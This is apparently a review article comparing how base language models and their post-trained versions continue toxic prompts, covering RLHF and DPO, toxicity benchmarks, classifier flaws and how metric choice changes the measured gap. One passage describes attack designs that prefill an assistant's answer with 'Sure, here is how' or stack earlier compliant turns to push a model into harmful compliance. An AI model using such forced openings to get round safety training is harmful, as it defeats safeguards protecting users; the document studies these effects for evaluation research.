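# Base and post-trained language models given the same toxic context

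## What is compared, and how misbehaviour is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build a chatbot from one in two phases. During pretraining, they fit the network to a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. During post-training, they adjust the base model further until it acts as an assistant, which answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. A base model and the post-trained model made from it are called a model pair.

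After post-training, a language model still generates text one token at a time, and each token still depends on everything already in the context. Hateful or harmful material in that context, called a poisoned prefix, can therefore lead either the base or the post-trained model to produce more of the same. Experiments are needed to measure how much weaker this effect is in the post-trained model, and the result depends on where the material appears, how long it is and what the experimenters count as misbehaviour.

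### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability p to the token that follows, and training lowers the sum of −log p over all positions. That sum has no term for whether a sentence is kind or cruel. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering data, and then trained to handle longer contexts. The midtraining data deliberately include some instructions and reasoning traces, so the base model has been trained on assistant-like text before post-training begins.

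*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The team turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. The first was supervised tuning, in which contractors wrote good answers to prompts and the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single number, to agree with the rankings. In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model wrote answers to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO shifted the model towards answers that scored well.

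A penalty holds the model near its supervised starting point. Write p₀ for that starting model, r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the model p that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The best possible p has a known form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their point of departure:

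p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal RLHF, in other words, reweights the answers that the starting model could already give. Suppose β is 0.5 and a harmful answer earns 2 points less than a refusal. The odds of the harmful answer against the refusal then fall by a factor of exp(4), about 55. They do not fall to zero, and no finite reward would take them there. (Real training only approximates this optimum.)

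Preference tuning can also do without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula round, so that the reward becomes β log(p/p₀) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and this term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, their method, DPO, minimises

−log σ( β log[p(a | x) / p₀(a | x)] − β log[p(b | x) / p₀(b | x)] ),

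where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each training step makes a more likely and b less likely, and the step is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Ettinger and colleagues combine several of these methods: Olmo 3 goes through supervised tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

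These steps make a model avoid harm only to the extent that the demonstrations, rankings or rewards favour doing so, and this alone can make two pairs of base and post-trained models differ a good deal. The contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful, and prioritised harmlessness and truthfulness only in the final evaluations.

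### Why a predictor continues hostile text in kind

People who open an online comment with an insult are more likely than most to keep insulting, and a network that predicts text well will reproduce this pattern. In a mild invented example, a notice begins "Whoever parked across two spaces again is a selfish moron, and". A base model might well continue "everyone on this floor is sick of him", because such notices tend to go on that way. A post-trained model might write "it may be worth asking the manager to repaint the lines". It could also continue the insult, but post-training makes that less likely, and the experiments measure by how much.

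Models without post-training have a strong tendency to match the toxicity of their prompts. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a large pretrained model of that name, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. The paper treats this as an example of the frequent observation that prompts sometimes influence large language models too strongly.

### The gap

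Let M be a model and c a poisoned prefix. The quantity of interest is the probability of harmful output given both:

P(harm | M, c) = the sum over all continuations y of p(y | M, c) × h(y),

where h(y) is 1 if y is harmful and 0 if it is not. Nobody can sum over all continuations, so experimenters sample a few and let a classifier or a judge supply h. The gap is the difference within a pair,

gap(c) = P(harm | base, c) − P(harm | post-trained, c),

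usually as an average over many prefixes. Where a study reports some other metric, the gap is the difference in that metric.

The rate of harm on clean prompts, those without poison, is a separate quantity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model misbehaves in 30% of cases without poison and 80% with it, while its post-trained version goes from 2% to 60%. The gap between the models shrinks from 28 points to 20. Post-training still reduces harm under poison, but the poison adds 58 points to the post-trained model's rate and only 50 to the base model's. Testing the post-trained model only on clean prompts would find the 2% rate and miss the 60%. The ratio between the two models' rates changes even more than the difference, since the base model misbehaves 15 times as often as the post-trained model without poison and 1.3 times as often with it.

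### Where the poison sits

Developers post-train a model on conversations in a fixed format, called the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's answer starts. Base models generally receive plain text. The template matters because a hateful sentence's position in it determines whether the sentence is part of the user's message or the assistant's answer.

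In completion experiments, the toxic context is a text for the model to complete, such as the first half of a sentence or of a web document. For a post-trained model, the experimenter must decide whether to supply it as plain text or inside a user's turn, where it becomes a message to respond to. For *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, a benchmark in 17 languages, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used a template wherever a model's documentation required one and added no further instructions.

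The toxic context can also include the opening of the model's own answer. The experimenter supplies a harmful request, the assistant marker and a few words of agreement such as "Sure, here is how", and the model continues from there. The natural measure is then recovery, meaning a return to refusal or harmless text. This design is directly relevant to shallow alignment, the claim that safety training changes a model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens of its answer.

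The toxic content can also come from earlier examples or turns, in which an assistant complied with harmful requests before the new request is made. None of the new answer is written in advance, so the pressure to comply comes from the pattern of earlier answers. Prefix length is measured in examples here, but in tokens for a half-finished sentence or a forced opening.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Much of the completion evidence rests on one dataset, *RealToxicityPrompts*. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it from sentences in a corpus of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored the sentences with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a text is to count as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Only 2.1% of documents in the corpus score 0.5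 or more, so a random sample would have contained little toxic text. The team instead drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal bands of the score. According to the paper's appendix, they kept sentences of 64 to 1,024 characters, split each one after half of its words, and scored the two halves separately. The first half is the prompt. The published set has 21,744 toxic prompts (those scoring 0.5 or more) and 77,272 non-toxic ones, with an average length of just under 12 tokens.

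Five models, none post-trained as an assistant, each generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt. With no prompt, the most toxic of GPT-2's 25 continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.44, and at least one scored 0.5 or higher in 33% of cases. These figures rose to 0.51 and 48% after non-toxic prompts, and to 0.75 and 88% after toxic prompts.

In the original human sentences, the toxicity of the two halves is slightly anti-correlated (r = −0.08), which does not fit the simple account of mirroring. The offensive part usually falls in only one half. Selection probably explains some of this, since if a sentence was chosen for its high overall toxicity and its first half is mild, its second half is likely to be harsh. *GLaM* likewise attributes the fairly high toxicity of human continuations after mild prompts to how the sentences were sampled. The human continuations are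 therefore a poor guide to what an accurate predictor of ordinary web text would write. Copying may contribute to the models' toxicity. In the same appendix, GPT-2 was more likely to swear after prompts that contained swearwords (r = 0.169), which Gehman and colleagues connect with a known bias of language models towards repeating their input.

### Scores, rates and divergences

Three common metrics start from the same material, several scored continuations for each prompt. Suppose that four continuations of one prompt score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.65. Their mean is 0.25, their maximum is 0.65, and at least one of them reaches the threshold of 0.5. Four continuations of another prompt score 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, with a mean of 0.10, a maximum of 0.20 and none over the threshold. Across the two prompts:

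- Average toxicity, the mean over all continuations, is 0.175.
- Expected maximum toxicity, the highest score for each prompt averaged over prompts, is 0.425.
- Toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one continuation at 0.5 or more, is 0.5.

Average toxicity describes typical output, while the other two metrics describe the worst of a batch, so the gap between two models can differ from one metric to another. The batch metrics also rise with batch size. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 short continuations per prompt, while Jain and colleagues drew 10 of up to 512 tokens, after prompts that averaged about 400 tokens, so the two studies' figures can't be compared directly.

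The classifier's faults affect all three metrics. Gehman and colleagues compared its labels with their own and found 88% agreement on web documents but 80% on text from GPT-2, which is the more relevant figure here. They also treat the score as a calibrated probability of toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers. They argue that a score corresponds to neither the prevalence nor the severity of harm, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial dataset that was half toxic. Their view seems better supported, and it implies that the 0.5 threshold is a convention.

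Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that the number of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts labelled toxic fell by 49% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them with a later version. Retraining affects the difference between two models' scores less than it affects either score alone, provided that the experimenters scored both models at the same time. The effect of text length is harder to correct for. The classifier processed only the first 501 characters of a text. This is more than enough for 20 tokens, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's completions averaged 524 characters in one comparison by Jain and colleagues, so the scores may not have reflected the ends of many of them. Very short completions can also make scores misleading. Jain and colleagues suspected that one small model received low toxicity scores because its completions were short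 and poor. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends after 31 December 2026, and re-running old evaluations will then be impossible.

Studies of forced openings and repeated examples usually measure the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge says the output fulfils. The judge may be a person or another language model with written criteria. Compliance is different from toxic wording. Courteous, accurate instructions for breaking into a neighbour's house would count as full compliance despite a low toxicity score, while a refusal full of swearing would get a high toxicity score without complying. Jain and colleagues compared Perspective with Llama Guard, a language model that classifies safety risks, on the same English outputs. The scores were correlated (r = 0.78), but Perspective was better at detecting explicit abuse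 and Llama Guard at identifying subtly unsafe text. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking contractors whether an output was potentially harmful because answering required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

Per-token divergence needs neither classifier nor judge. The experimenter feeds one fixed text to both models and, at each position, computes

the sum over tokens v of p_post(v) × log[p_post(v) / p_base(v)],

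which is the KL divergence again. If only two tokens are possible, an insult and a neutral word, and the base model gives each 0.5 while the post-trained model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 0.37. Where the two models agree it is zero. It registers every difference between them, though, including harmless ones of style.

### Which pairs exist

A matched comparison requires both the base model and its post-trained version, which for most purposes means that the base weights must be published. Companies that sell access to their strongest models seldom publish base weights, so most of the evidence concerns open models. Even some open models lack a published base. Ettinger and colleagues note that this is true of Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor of Olmo 3. By contrast, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists chains of checkpoints for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 that run from the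 base model through supervised tuning and DPO to the final assistant. With these, an experimenter can test the effect of each stage separately.

The published base is not always the exact parent of the tuned model. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, used 21 checkpoints from seven such lineages. InternLM2 has two public pretrained versions, but only one is the documented parent of the supervised model; the other had additional pretraining. The listed parent of the supervised SmolLM2 model is a version with an 8,000-token context, but the study used the published 1.7-billion-parameter endpoint as the base, so that pair is only approximately matched.

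## Experiments in which both models complete toxic sentences

When a base model and its post-trained version continue the same toxic prompt, the post-trained model usually writes less toxic text, but the gap varies widely. Some post-trained models almost never write toxic continuations, others do so for most toxic prompts, and a few are no less toxic than their base models. Part of this variation comes from the post-training data. The rest comes from the experiments, which differ in their instructions to the models, their sampling and their classifiers.

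### GPT-3 and InstructGPT

In an early comparison, published with InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had GPT-3 and its post-trained versions complete 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread roughly evenly over the range of prompt toxicity. Each prompt appeared alone in the neutral condition, after an instruction to be polite and unbiased in the respectful condition, and after an instruction to use the most biased and offensive language possible in the offensive condition. The models always chose the most likely next token and stopped at the first line break. Perspective API scored the completions.

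InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 after the respectful instruction. Without an instruction the difference disappeared, and after the offensive instruction InstructGPT was much more toxic. Contractors also rated completions of 1,729 prompts by three models of the largest size, with the respectful instruction and with no instruction. They too found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 in the first case and about as toxic in the second.

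The likely reason is that this round of post-training mainly taught the model to do what the user asks. That would explain why an instruction to be polite or offensive affects InstructGPT more than GPT-3, and why InstructGPT tends to continue a hateful half-sentence in the same tone when it has no instruction. The result probably does not extend to later models trained to refuse.

The contractors rated the model with only supervised tuning as the least toxic. They also rated its completions as the least plausible continuations and ranked them last. The team suspected that it often wrote very short or broken text. Later studies relied mostly on classifiers, which don't measure whether a completion makes sense.

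Later researchers have reused the toxic and non-toxic prompts from *DecodingTrust*, a 2023 benchmark. *DecodingTrust* did not compare base models with their own post-trained versions, so it could not separate the effect of post-training from other differences between models.

### Short prompts

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, compared the base and post-trained versions of four small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B. The number before each B is the approximate parameter count in billions. They couldn't include Microsoft's Phi models because Microsoft had not released the base versions. Of their 2,400 prompts, 1,000 were a random sample of RealToxicityPrompts and another 1,000 were prompts from that dataset with a severe toxicity score above 0.75. The remaining 400 came from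 a different benchmark, with 100 each on race, gender, age and religion.

Each model wrote one completion of at most 50 tokens per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. A classifier called RoBERTa then gave the completion a score between 0 and 1 for hate speech, and the team counted scores above 0.5 as toxic. On the severe prompts, all four post-trained models did better than their base models:

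- Llama-2-7B fell from 15.2% toxic completions to 7.8%.
- Llama-3.1-8B fell from 14.0% to 7.2%.
- Gemma-2B fell from 8.7% to 1.5%.
- Gemma-2-2B fell from 10.4% to 1.1%.

Even the base models' rates are far below the 88% that Gehman and colleagues found for GPT-2 on toxic prompts. One reason is that Hawkins and colleagues took one completion per prompt instead of 25. Another is that the classifier detects abuse of groups defined by characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or gender, so it might not count a completion full of ordinary swearing.

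Over all 2,400 prompts, the rate of toxic completions fell from 9.2% to 6.3% for Llama-2-7B, from 7.8% to 4.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5.0% to 1.1% for Gemma-2B and from 6.6% to 0.6% for Gemma-2-2B. The team used a Bayesian model to estimate the difference in average classifier score within each pair, and concluded that all four differences were credible. But the totals depend heavily on the severe prompts, which account for 152 of the 220 toxic completions by the Llama-2-7B base model. On the random sample, no base or post-trained model exceeded 2.8%, so any gap between them had to be small.

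After post-training, Llama-2-7B's rate rose on three subsets, from 2.2% to 2.8% on the random sample, from 11% to 12% on prompts about race, and from 7% to 15% on prompts about gender. Llama-3.1-8B improved on every subset except religion, where its rate rose from 4% to 9%. Each topic has 100 prompts, so these increases amount to one completion on race, eight on gender, and five on religion. The increases on race and the random sample could easily be due to chance. The increase on gender is more worrying, but confirming it would require a larger set of prompts.

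Sampling several completions per prompt gives much higher rates. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, used the DecodingTrust prompts and scored the outputs of seven models with Perspective API. Two pairs were among the seven:

| Model | Prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, base → post-trained | "Toxicity probability", base → post-trained |
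|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Toxic | 0.84 → 0.56 | 98.75% → 62.79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Non-toxic | 0.35 → 0.22 | 20.33% → 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B | Toxic | 0.86 → 0.66 | 99.50% → 79.26% |
| Mistral 7B | Non-toxic | 0.35 → 0.19 | 21.67% → 4.67% |

Zhang and colleagues define toxicity probability, the last column, as the average toxicity score over several outputs, written as a percentage. That can't be right, because an average can't exceed a maximum, and 98.75% is well above the expected maximum of 0.84 for the same model and prompts. The numbers look much more like the usual measure, which is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic output. If so, the post-trained Llama model wrote something toxic at least once for nearly two thirds of the toxic prompts, and the post-trained Mistral model for about four fifths. The base models are so close to 100% that this metric hardly measures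 how toxic they are, but expected maximum toxicity also falls with post-training in all four rows.

Zhang and colleagues also read some of the outputs that scored at least 0.7. The kind of toxicity in the prompt, such as insult or profanity, often carried over into the output, but its severity followed no consistent pattern. Among outputs that scored at least 0.8, all the models had similarly high profanity and insult scores. This could mean that post-training makes very toxic outputs rarer but not milder, although selecting outputs by their score would make the models look alike either way.

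One example shows a weakness of scoring a whole completion with a single number. The prompt is an unfinished insult. The completion finishes it with a swearword and then adds, "I can't engage with that kind of language." A reader would see that the model continued the abuse and then recovered, but a classifier gives the whole text one score, and the metrics in the table don't record the recovery.

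### Six pairs on the same prompts

The most systematic evidence on short prompts comes from *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2026). The team reduced RealToxicityPrompts to about 22,000 prompts while checking that the distribution of toxicity scores did not differ significantly from that of the full set. Each model generated 25 completions per prompt. The team sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but restricted each choice to the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.

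Perspective API scored the completions for six attributes: general toxicity, profanity, insult, sexual explicitness, identity attack and threat. A prompt counted as toxic for an attribute if it scored at least 0.5 on it. Averaged over the six attributes, expected maximum toxicity was as follows:

| Pair | Toxic prompts, base → post-trained | Other prompts, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.58 → 0.42 | 0.25 → 0.08 |
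| OLMo-2 | 0.63 → 0.36 | 0.25 → 0.08 |
| Llama-2 | 0.63 → 0.21 | 0.25 → 0.09 |
| Llama-3 | 0.63 → 0.38 | 0.25 → 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.62 → 0.35 | 0.25 → 0.08 |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 0.62 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.07 |
| Average | 0.62 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.09 |

The base models barely differ from one another. OLMo is slightly less toxic than the rest, which Waldis and colleagues attribute to its carefully filtered pretraining data. The post-trained models are also nearly identical on non-toxic prompts, with values between 0.07 and 0.09. They differ substantially only on toxic prompts, where OLMo-Instruct scores twice as high as Llama-2-Chat. Testing these six assistants only on non-toxic text would therefore miss the differences in how well their post-training worked.

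Waldis and colleagues think differences in the instruction data explain the spread. That is plausible, but developers don't always publish these data, and the pairs differ in other ways. The team also tested versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 that other researchers had trained with DPO specifically to avoid toxic text. Ordinary instruction tuning could reduce toxicity to a similar level, particularly on non-toxic prompts.

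A post-trained model might score well only because it fills its completions with stock phrases such as "as a helpful assistant". To check this, Waldis and colleagues found the post-trained models' most common five-word sequences and gradually removed the completions that contained them. The remaining completions were slightly more toxic but still less toxic than the base models' completions, so stock phrases explain some of the gap but not most of it.

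The wording of the request also affects the scores. In a separate test, the team asked the post-trained models to complete the text using four slightly different instructions, such as "Complete the following text without explanation." On toxic prompts, the scores varied between wordings by up to 0.09 in either direction for the insult attribute of Llama-3.1-Instruct. This is smaller than any of the six gaps in the table but large enough to change how the post-trained models rank.

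The post-trained models' completions were also close in toxicity to the human text in the dataset. On toxic prompts, their expected maximum toxicity was only 0.01 above the toxicity of the original second halves of the sentences, while the base models' was 0.28 above it. These results are not enough to call the post-trained models' behaviour human-level, because the way the dataset was built distorts the human baseline. The comparison is also biased against the models, since it sets the worst of 25 completions against a single human one.

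The paper lists the instruct model's download name for both the base and instruct versions of Llama-3. This is probably a mistake in the list, because the model labeled as base scores 0.63 on toxic prompts, similar to the other base models, while the instruct model scores 0.38.

Llama-2-Chat is the least toxic of the six post-trained models on toxic prompts here, but in the experiment by Hawkins and colleagues it had the highest toxicity rate of the four, both overall and on severe prompts. The two studies used different classifiers, took different numbers of completions and compared Llama-2-Chat with partly different models. The difference in classifiers seems the most likely explanation. A model can avoid the swearing and insults that Perspective detects well and still write sentences about a social group that a hate-speech classifier flags, perhaps even while objecting to the prompt. Nobody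 has tested this explanation by running both classifiers on the same completions, so for now the direction of the gap between Llama-2 and Llama-2-Chat is much better established than its size.

### Long prompts

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* uses halves of web documents as prompts instead of halves of sentences. The prompts average about 400 tokens. Jain and colleagues tested 62 models on samples of 5,000 prompts per language and grouped them into base models, models with instruction tuning, and models with preference tuning. They sampled at temperature 0.7, which somewhat raises the probability of tokens that were already likely.

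Base models had an average toxicity of 0.281. For the other two categories, the paper's text gives effect sizes, which are the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Instruction-tuned models were 0.40 standard deviations below base models, and preference-tuned models were 0.43 below. Many models in the study have standard deviations of about 0.2, so both reductions are very roughly 0.08. The two tuned categories barely differed from each other, with an effect size of 0.02.

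The categories contain different model families, and not every model received prompts in the same languages, so these averages could reflect more than post-training. The paper's full results do include several matched pairs:

| Base and post-trained model | Language of prompts | Average toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Chat | German, English, Spanish, French | 0.271 → 0.093 | 48.1% → 0.7% |
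| Llama-2-13B and Chat | German, English, Spanish, French | 0.298 → 0.076 | 50.7% → 0.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Instruct-v0.1 | German, English, Spanish, French | 0.273 → 0.184 | 46.0% → 34.4% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B and Zephyr | German, English, Spanish, French | 0.303 → 0.173 | 47.6% → 29.3% |
| Swallow-7B and Instruct | Japanese | 0.311 → 0.159 | 52.0% → 45.4% |
| MPT-7B and Instruct | English | 0.285 → 0.287 | 44.3% → 45.2% |

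Post-training almost eliminated toxic completions in the two Llama-2 models but made no difference to MPT-7B, an open model from MosaicML. The average for a whole category doesn't show this difference. Post-training halved the average toxicity of Swallow-7B, a Japanese model, but hardly reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion.

These figures cover prompts of every toxicity level, since Jain and colleagues sampled documents evenly from four bands of toxicity scores between 0 and 1. Llama-2-7B-Chat's 0.7% is therefore its rate across toxic and non-toxic prompts combined.

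### How closely the output follows the prompt

A model can be less toxic overall and still become more toxic as its prompts do. Jain and colleagues measured this by calculating the correlation between the toxicity of each prompt and that of its continuation. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relation. Post-training lowered the correlation from 0.65 in base models to 0.44 in instruction-tuned models and 0.49 in preference-tuned models, so more toxic prompts still tended to produce more toxic continuations.

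The correlation was weaker for highly toxic prompts, at 0.18 in instruction-tuned models and 0.16 in preference-tuned ones, than for prompts of low toxicity, at 0.32 and 0.43. Preference-tuned models follow the tone of mild prompts more closely than instruction-tuned models do, which accounts for much of their higher overall correlation. Jain and colleagues conclude that preference tuning protects better against highly toxic prompts, but the difference between 0.16 and 0.18 is too small to support that conclusion, especially when average toxicity in the two categories is almost the same.

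Some of the drop within each group of prompts also occurs because correlations tend to shrink over a narrower range of values, and each group covers only part of the range. Waldis and colleagues report the same split for base models on their short prompts, though they correlate prompt toxicity with the highest score among the 25 completions. Their base models had a correlation of 0.41 on non-toxic prompts and 0.29 on toxic ones, while the post-trained versions had 0.52 and 0.11. The correlation is therefore weaker on toxic prompts for base models too, and post-training makes the difference much larger.

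A low correlation between the toxicity of prompts and completions doesn't mean the completions are low in toxicity. A model that responded to every toxic prompt with equally vile text would have a correlation of zero. A milder case appears in data from Waldis and colleagues, where Llama-3.1-Instruct's worst completions of toxic prompts are more toxic than Llama-2-Chat's (expected maximum toxicity of 0.35 versus 0.21), even though their toxicity depends less on exactly how toxic the prompt was (correlation of 0.03 versus 0.13).

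### When post-training makes no difference

The clearest contrary result comes from a different group with a similar name, Jain, Saifullah and colleagues (2023), in *Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They added swearwords to the end of sentences from Wikipedia, for example putting the same swearword twice after a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi. They measured how often the model's continuation contained a word from a public list of obscene terms, and subtracted the share of prompts that already contained one. A second version of the test, which needed no sampling, added up the probability that the model gave to words on the list at each position, and compared the result with and without the added swearwords.

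Six instruction-tuned models showed no average difference in toxicity from their base versions, though individual models did change. Dolly-V2 7B, an instruction-tuned model from Databricks, had the lowest score of all, and MPT-7B-Instruct swore less than its base model. WizardLM, trained on an unfiltered collection of ChatGPT conversations, was more toxic than a model trained on a filtered version of the same collection. The metric seems sound enough for explicit profanity, as both versions of the test agreed closely with scores from Perspective API.

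Jain, Saifullah and colleagues attribute this to the training data. They suspect that MPT-7B-Instruct did well because its data included examples from Anthropic meant to teach harmlessness. On this view, teaching a model to follow instructions can make it more or less profane, depending on what the example answers contain. Most of the instruct models in this experiment date from early 2023, when small open models often had little or no safety training, so they are poor stand-ins for the Llama and Gemma assistants, whose developers say they actively tried to reduce toxicity.

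Other results fit this explanation. Jain and colleagues tested Llama models tuned on the same preference data with different methods, and the choice of method made almost no difference to toxicity. The models' average toxicity scores on English prompts were between about 0.27 and 0.29, close to the 0.281 average for base models. The study does not report a score for their untuned parent, so this is not a matched comparison, but it suggests that preference tuning reduces toxicity only if the preference data favors less toxic responses. Further tuning can also raise toxicity, depending on the data. When Hawkins and colleagues tuned already post-trained assistants on Databricks' ordinary instruction data, toxicity rose in most of them.

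Training data can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies got different results for MPT-7B. Its instruct version was less toxic than the base model after Wikipedia sentences with added swearwords, but not after long web documents. The model files have the same names in both papers, but the contexts and metrics were different.

The experiments use different contexts and different metrics. Either difference could produce the conflicting results for MPT-7B, and the published experiments do not separate them. A swearword after a sentence about Messi is out of place, and the most natural continuation may be another sentence about football. Half of an obscene web page has an established topic and style, so a faithful continuation is also obscene. An instruct model could easily learn to ignore the stray swearword without learning to avoid continuing the web page with more obscenity.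 The word list counts only profanity, so a model could stop swearing and still write hostile text that Perspective would flag.

### The amount of toxic text

These studies don't show whether the gap between the two models shrinks as the toxic prefix gets longer. The prefixes range from a few swearwords to a whole web page, but no study varies the length for a fixed model pair and reports the gap at each length.

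Jain, Saifullah and colleagues come closest. In an appendix, they varied the number of swearwords after each Wikipedia sentence. On average, toxicity rose with the number of swearwords, except that two led to more toxicity than three. They suggest that a doubled swearword may be a special trigger for toxic text. They report this result for the models in general, not for base and instruct versions separately, so we can't tell whether the gap between them changed. They also tested a very small range, from one to three swearwords.

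Jain and colleagues found that multilingual models wrote more toxic text after the long prompts of PolygloToxicityPrompts than after either translations of RealToxicityPrompts or messages that users had sent to ChatGPT. They think prompt length is a likely reason. It may be, but the datasets also differ in other ways. For example, the messages to ChatGPT are complete requests, while the prompts from web documents break off in the middle. The multilingual models that the paper names had also all been post-trained, so this comparison can't show a gap between base and post-trained models.

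Comparing one pair of models across two studies has the same problem. Expected maximum toxicity falls from 0.63 for the base Llama-2-7B to 0.21 for the post-trained version on the short toxic prompts of Waldis and colleagues, and from 0.485 to 0.157 on the long prompts of Jain and colleagues. Both are reductions of about two thirds, but prompt length may still matter, because the studies differed in other ways that could have hidden its effect. The short prompts were all toxic and in English, while the long ones covered every level of toxicity and four languages. The studies also took different numbers of completions and scored different attributes.

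A cleaner experiment would use long documents that are about equally toxic throughout. The experimenter would cut each document at one fixed point and prompt both the base model and its post-trained version with the last 10, 50, 200 and 400 tokens before the cut, each as a separate prompt. The text immediately before the completion would then stay the same, and only the amount of toxic context would change. The number and length of completions, the classifier and any instructions would also have to stay fixed. PolygloToxicityPrompts already contains documents long enough for this.

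## How the choice of metric changes the gap

Two experimenters can start from the same completions and still disagree about whether post-training helps less when the context is toxic. One may subtract the two models' toxicity rates while the other divides them, and they may use different classifiers or different numbers of completions per prompt. These choices change the size of the gap and, in some comparisons, reverse the conclusion.

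### One pair on three scales

Take Llama 3.1 8B and its post-trained version in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic completion fell from 98.75% for the base model to 62.79% for the post-trained one. On non-toxic prompts it fell from 20.33% to 2.58%. (This reads their "toxicity probability" in the usual way, since their own definition can't be right.)

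The share of toxic prompts with a toxic completion is 98.75% for the base model and 62.79% for the post-trained model, a difference of 36 percentage points. Dividing that difference by the base model's rate gives a relative reduction of 36%. The odds ratio instead uses each model's odds, which are the share of prompts with a toxic completion divided by the share without one. The odds are 79 for the base model (98.75/1.25) and about 1.7 for the post-trained model (62.79/37.21), so the odds ratio is about 47.

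| Scale | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Does post-training help less on toxic prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 36 points | 18 points | No |
| Relative reduction | 36% | 87% | Yes |
| Odds ratio | 47 | 10 | No |

The three metrics follow the same pattern for the Mistral 7B pair in that experiment. The differences are 20 and 17 points, the relative reductions are 20% and 78%, and the odds ratios are about 52 and 6.

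The claim that post-training helps less in toxic contexts is true when measured by the relative reduction, but false when measured by the difference or the odds ratio. The difference is the natural choice for finding how many prompts in a hundred stop producing toxic text. The relative reduction gives the share of the base model's failures that post-training removes, but it depends on which outcome one counts. The share of toxic prompts with no toxic completion rose from 1.25% to 37.21%, a factor of 30, while the share of non-toxic prompts with none rose from 79.67% to 97.42%, a factor of 1.2. By this ratio, post-training helps far more on toxic prompts. The odds ratio has the same size whichever outcome one counts, but it becomes unstable near 0% and 100%. If the base model's rate on toxic prompts had been one point lower, at 97.75%, the odds ratio would have been 26 instead of 47.

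Expected maximum toxicity, calculated from the same completions, fell by 33% on toxic prompts and 37% on non-toxic ones, so the two relative reductions are almost equal on this metric.

### Saturation

A rate of 98.75% leaves almost no room for a worse result, and the number of completions per prompt is partly responsible. If each completion is toxic with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one toxic completion among K is

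1 − (1 − p)^K.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many completions they took. Suppose that it was 25, as in the original RealToxicityPrompts experiments, and that every toxic prompt has the same p. The rates of 98.75% and 62.79% then imply that about 16% of the base model's single completions are toxic and about 4% of the post-trained model's. With these two probabilities held fixed, the gap depends on K as follows:

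| Completions per prompt | Base | Post-trained | Difference | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 3.9% | 12 points | 76% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 58.4% | 17.9% | 40 points | 69% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 82.7% | 32.7% | 50 points | 60% | 9.8 |
| 25 | 98.75% | 62.79% | 36 points | 36% | 47 |
| 100 | 100.0% | 98.1% | 2 points | 2% | about 800,000 |

The two models are the same in every row. The difference between them grows until the base model approaches 100%, then shrinks as the post-trained model catches up, while the odds ratio keeps rising without limit. An experimenter could report that post-training halves the problem under toxic context after taking 10 completions, or that it makes almost no difference after taking 100.

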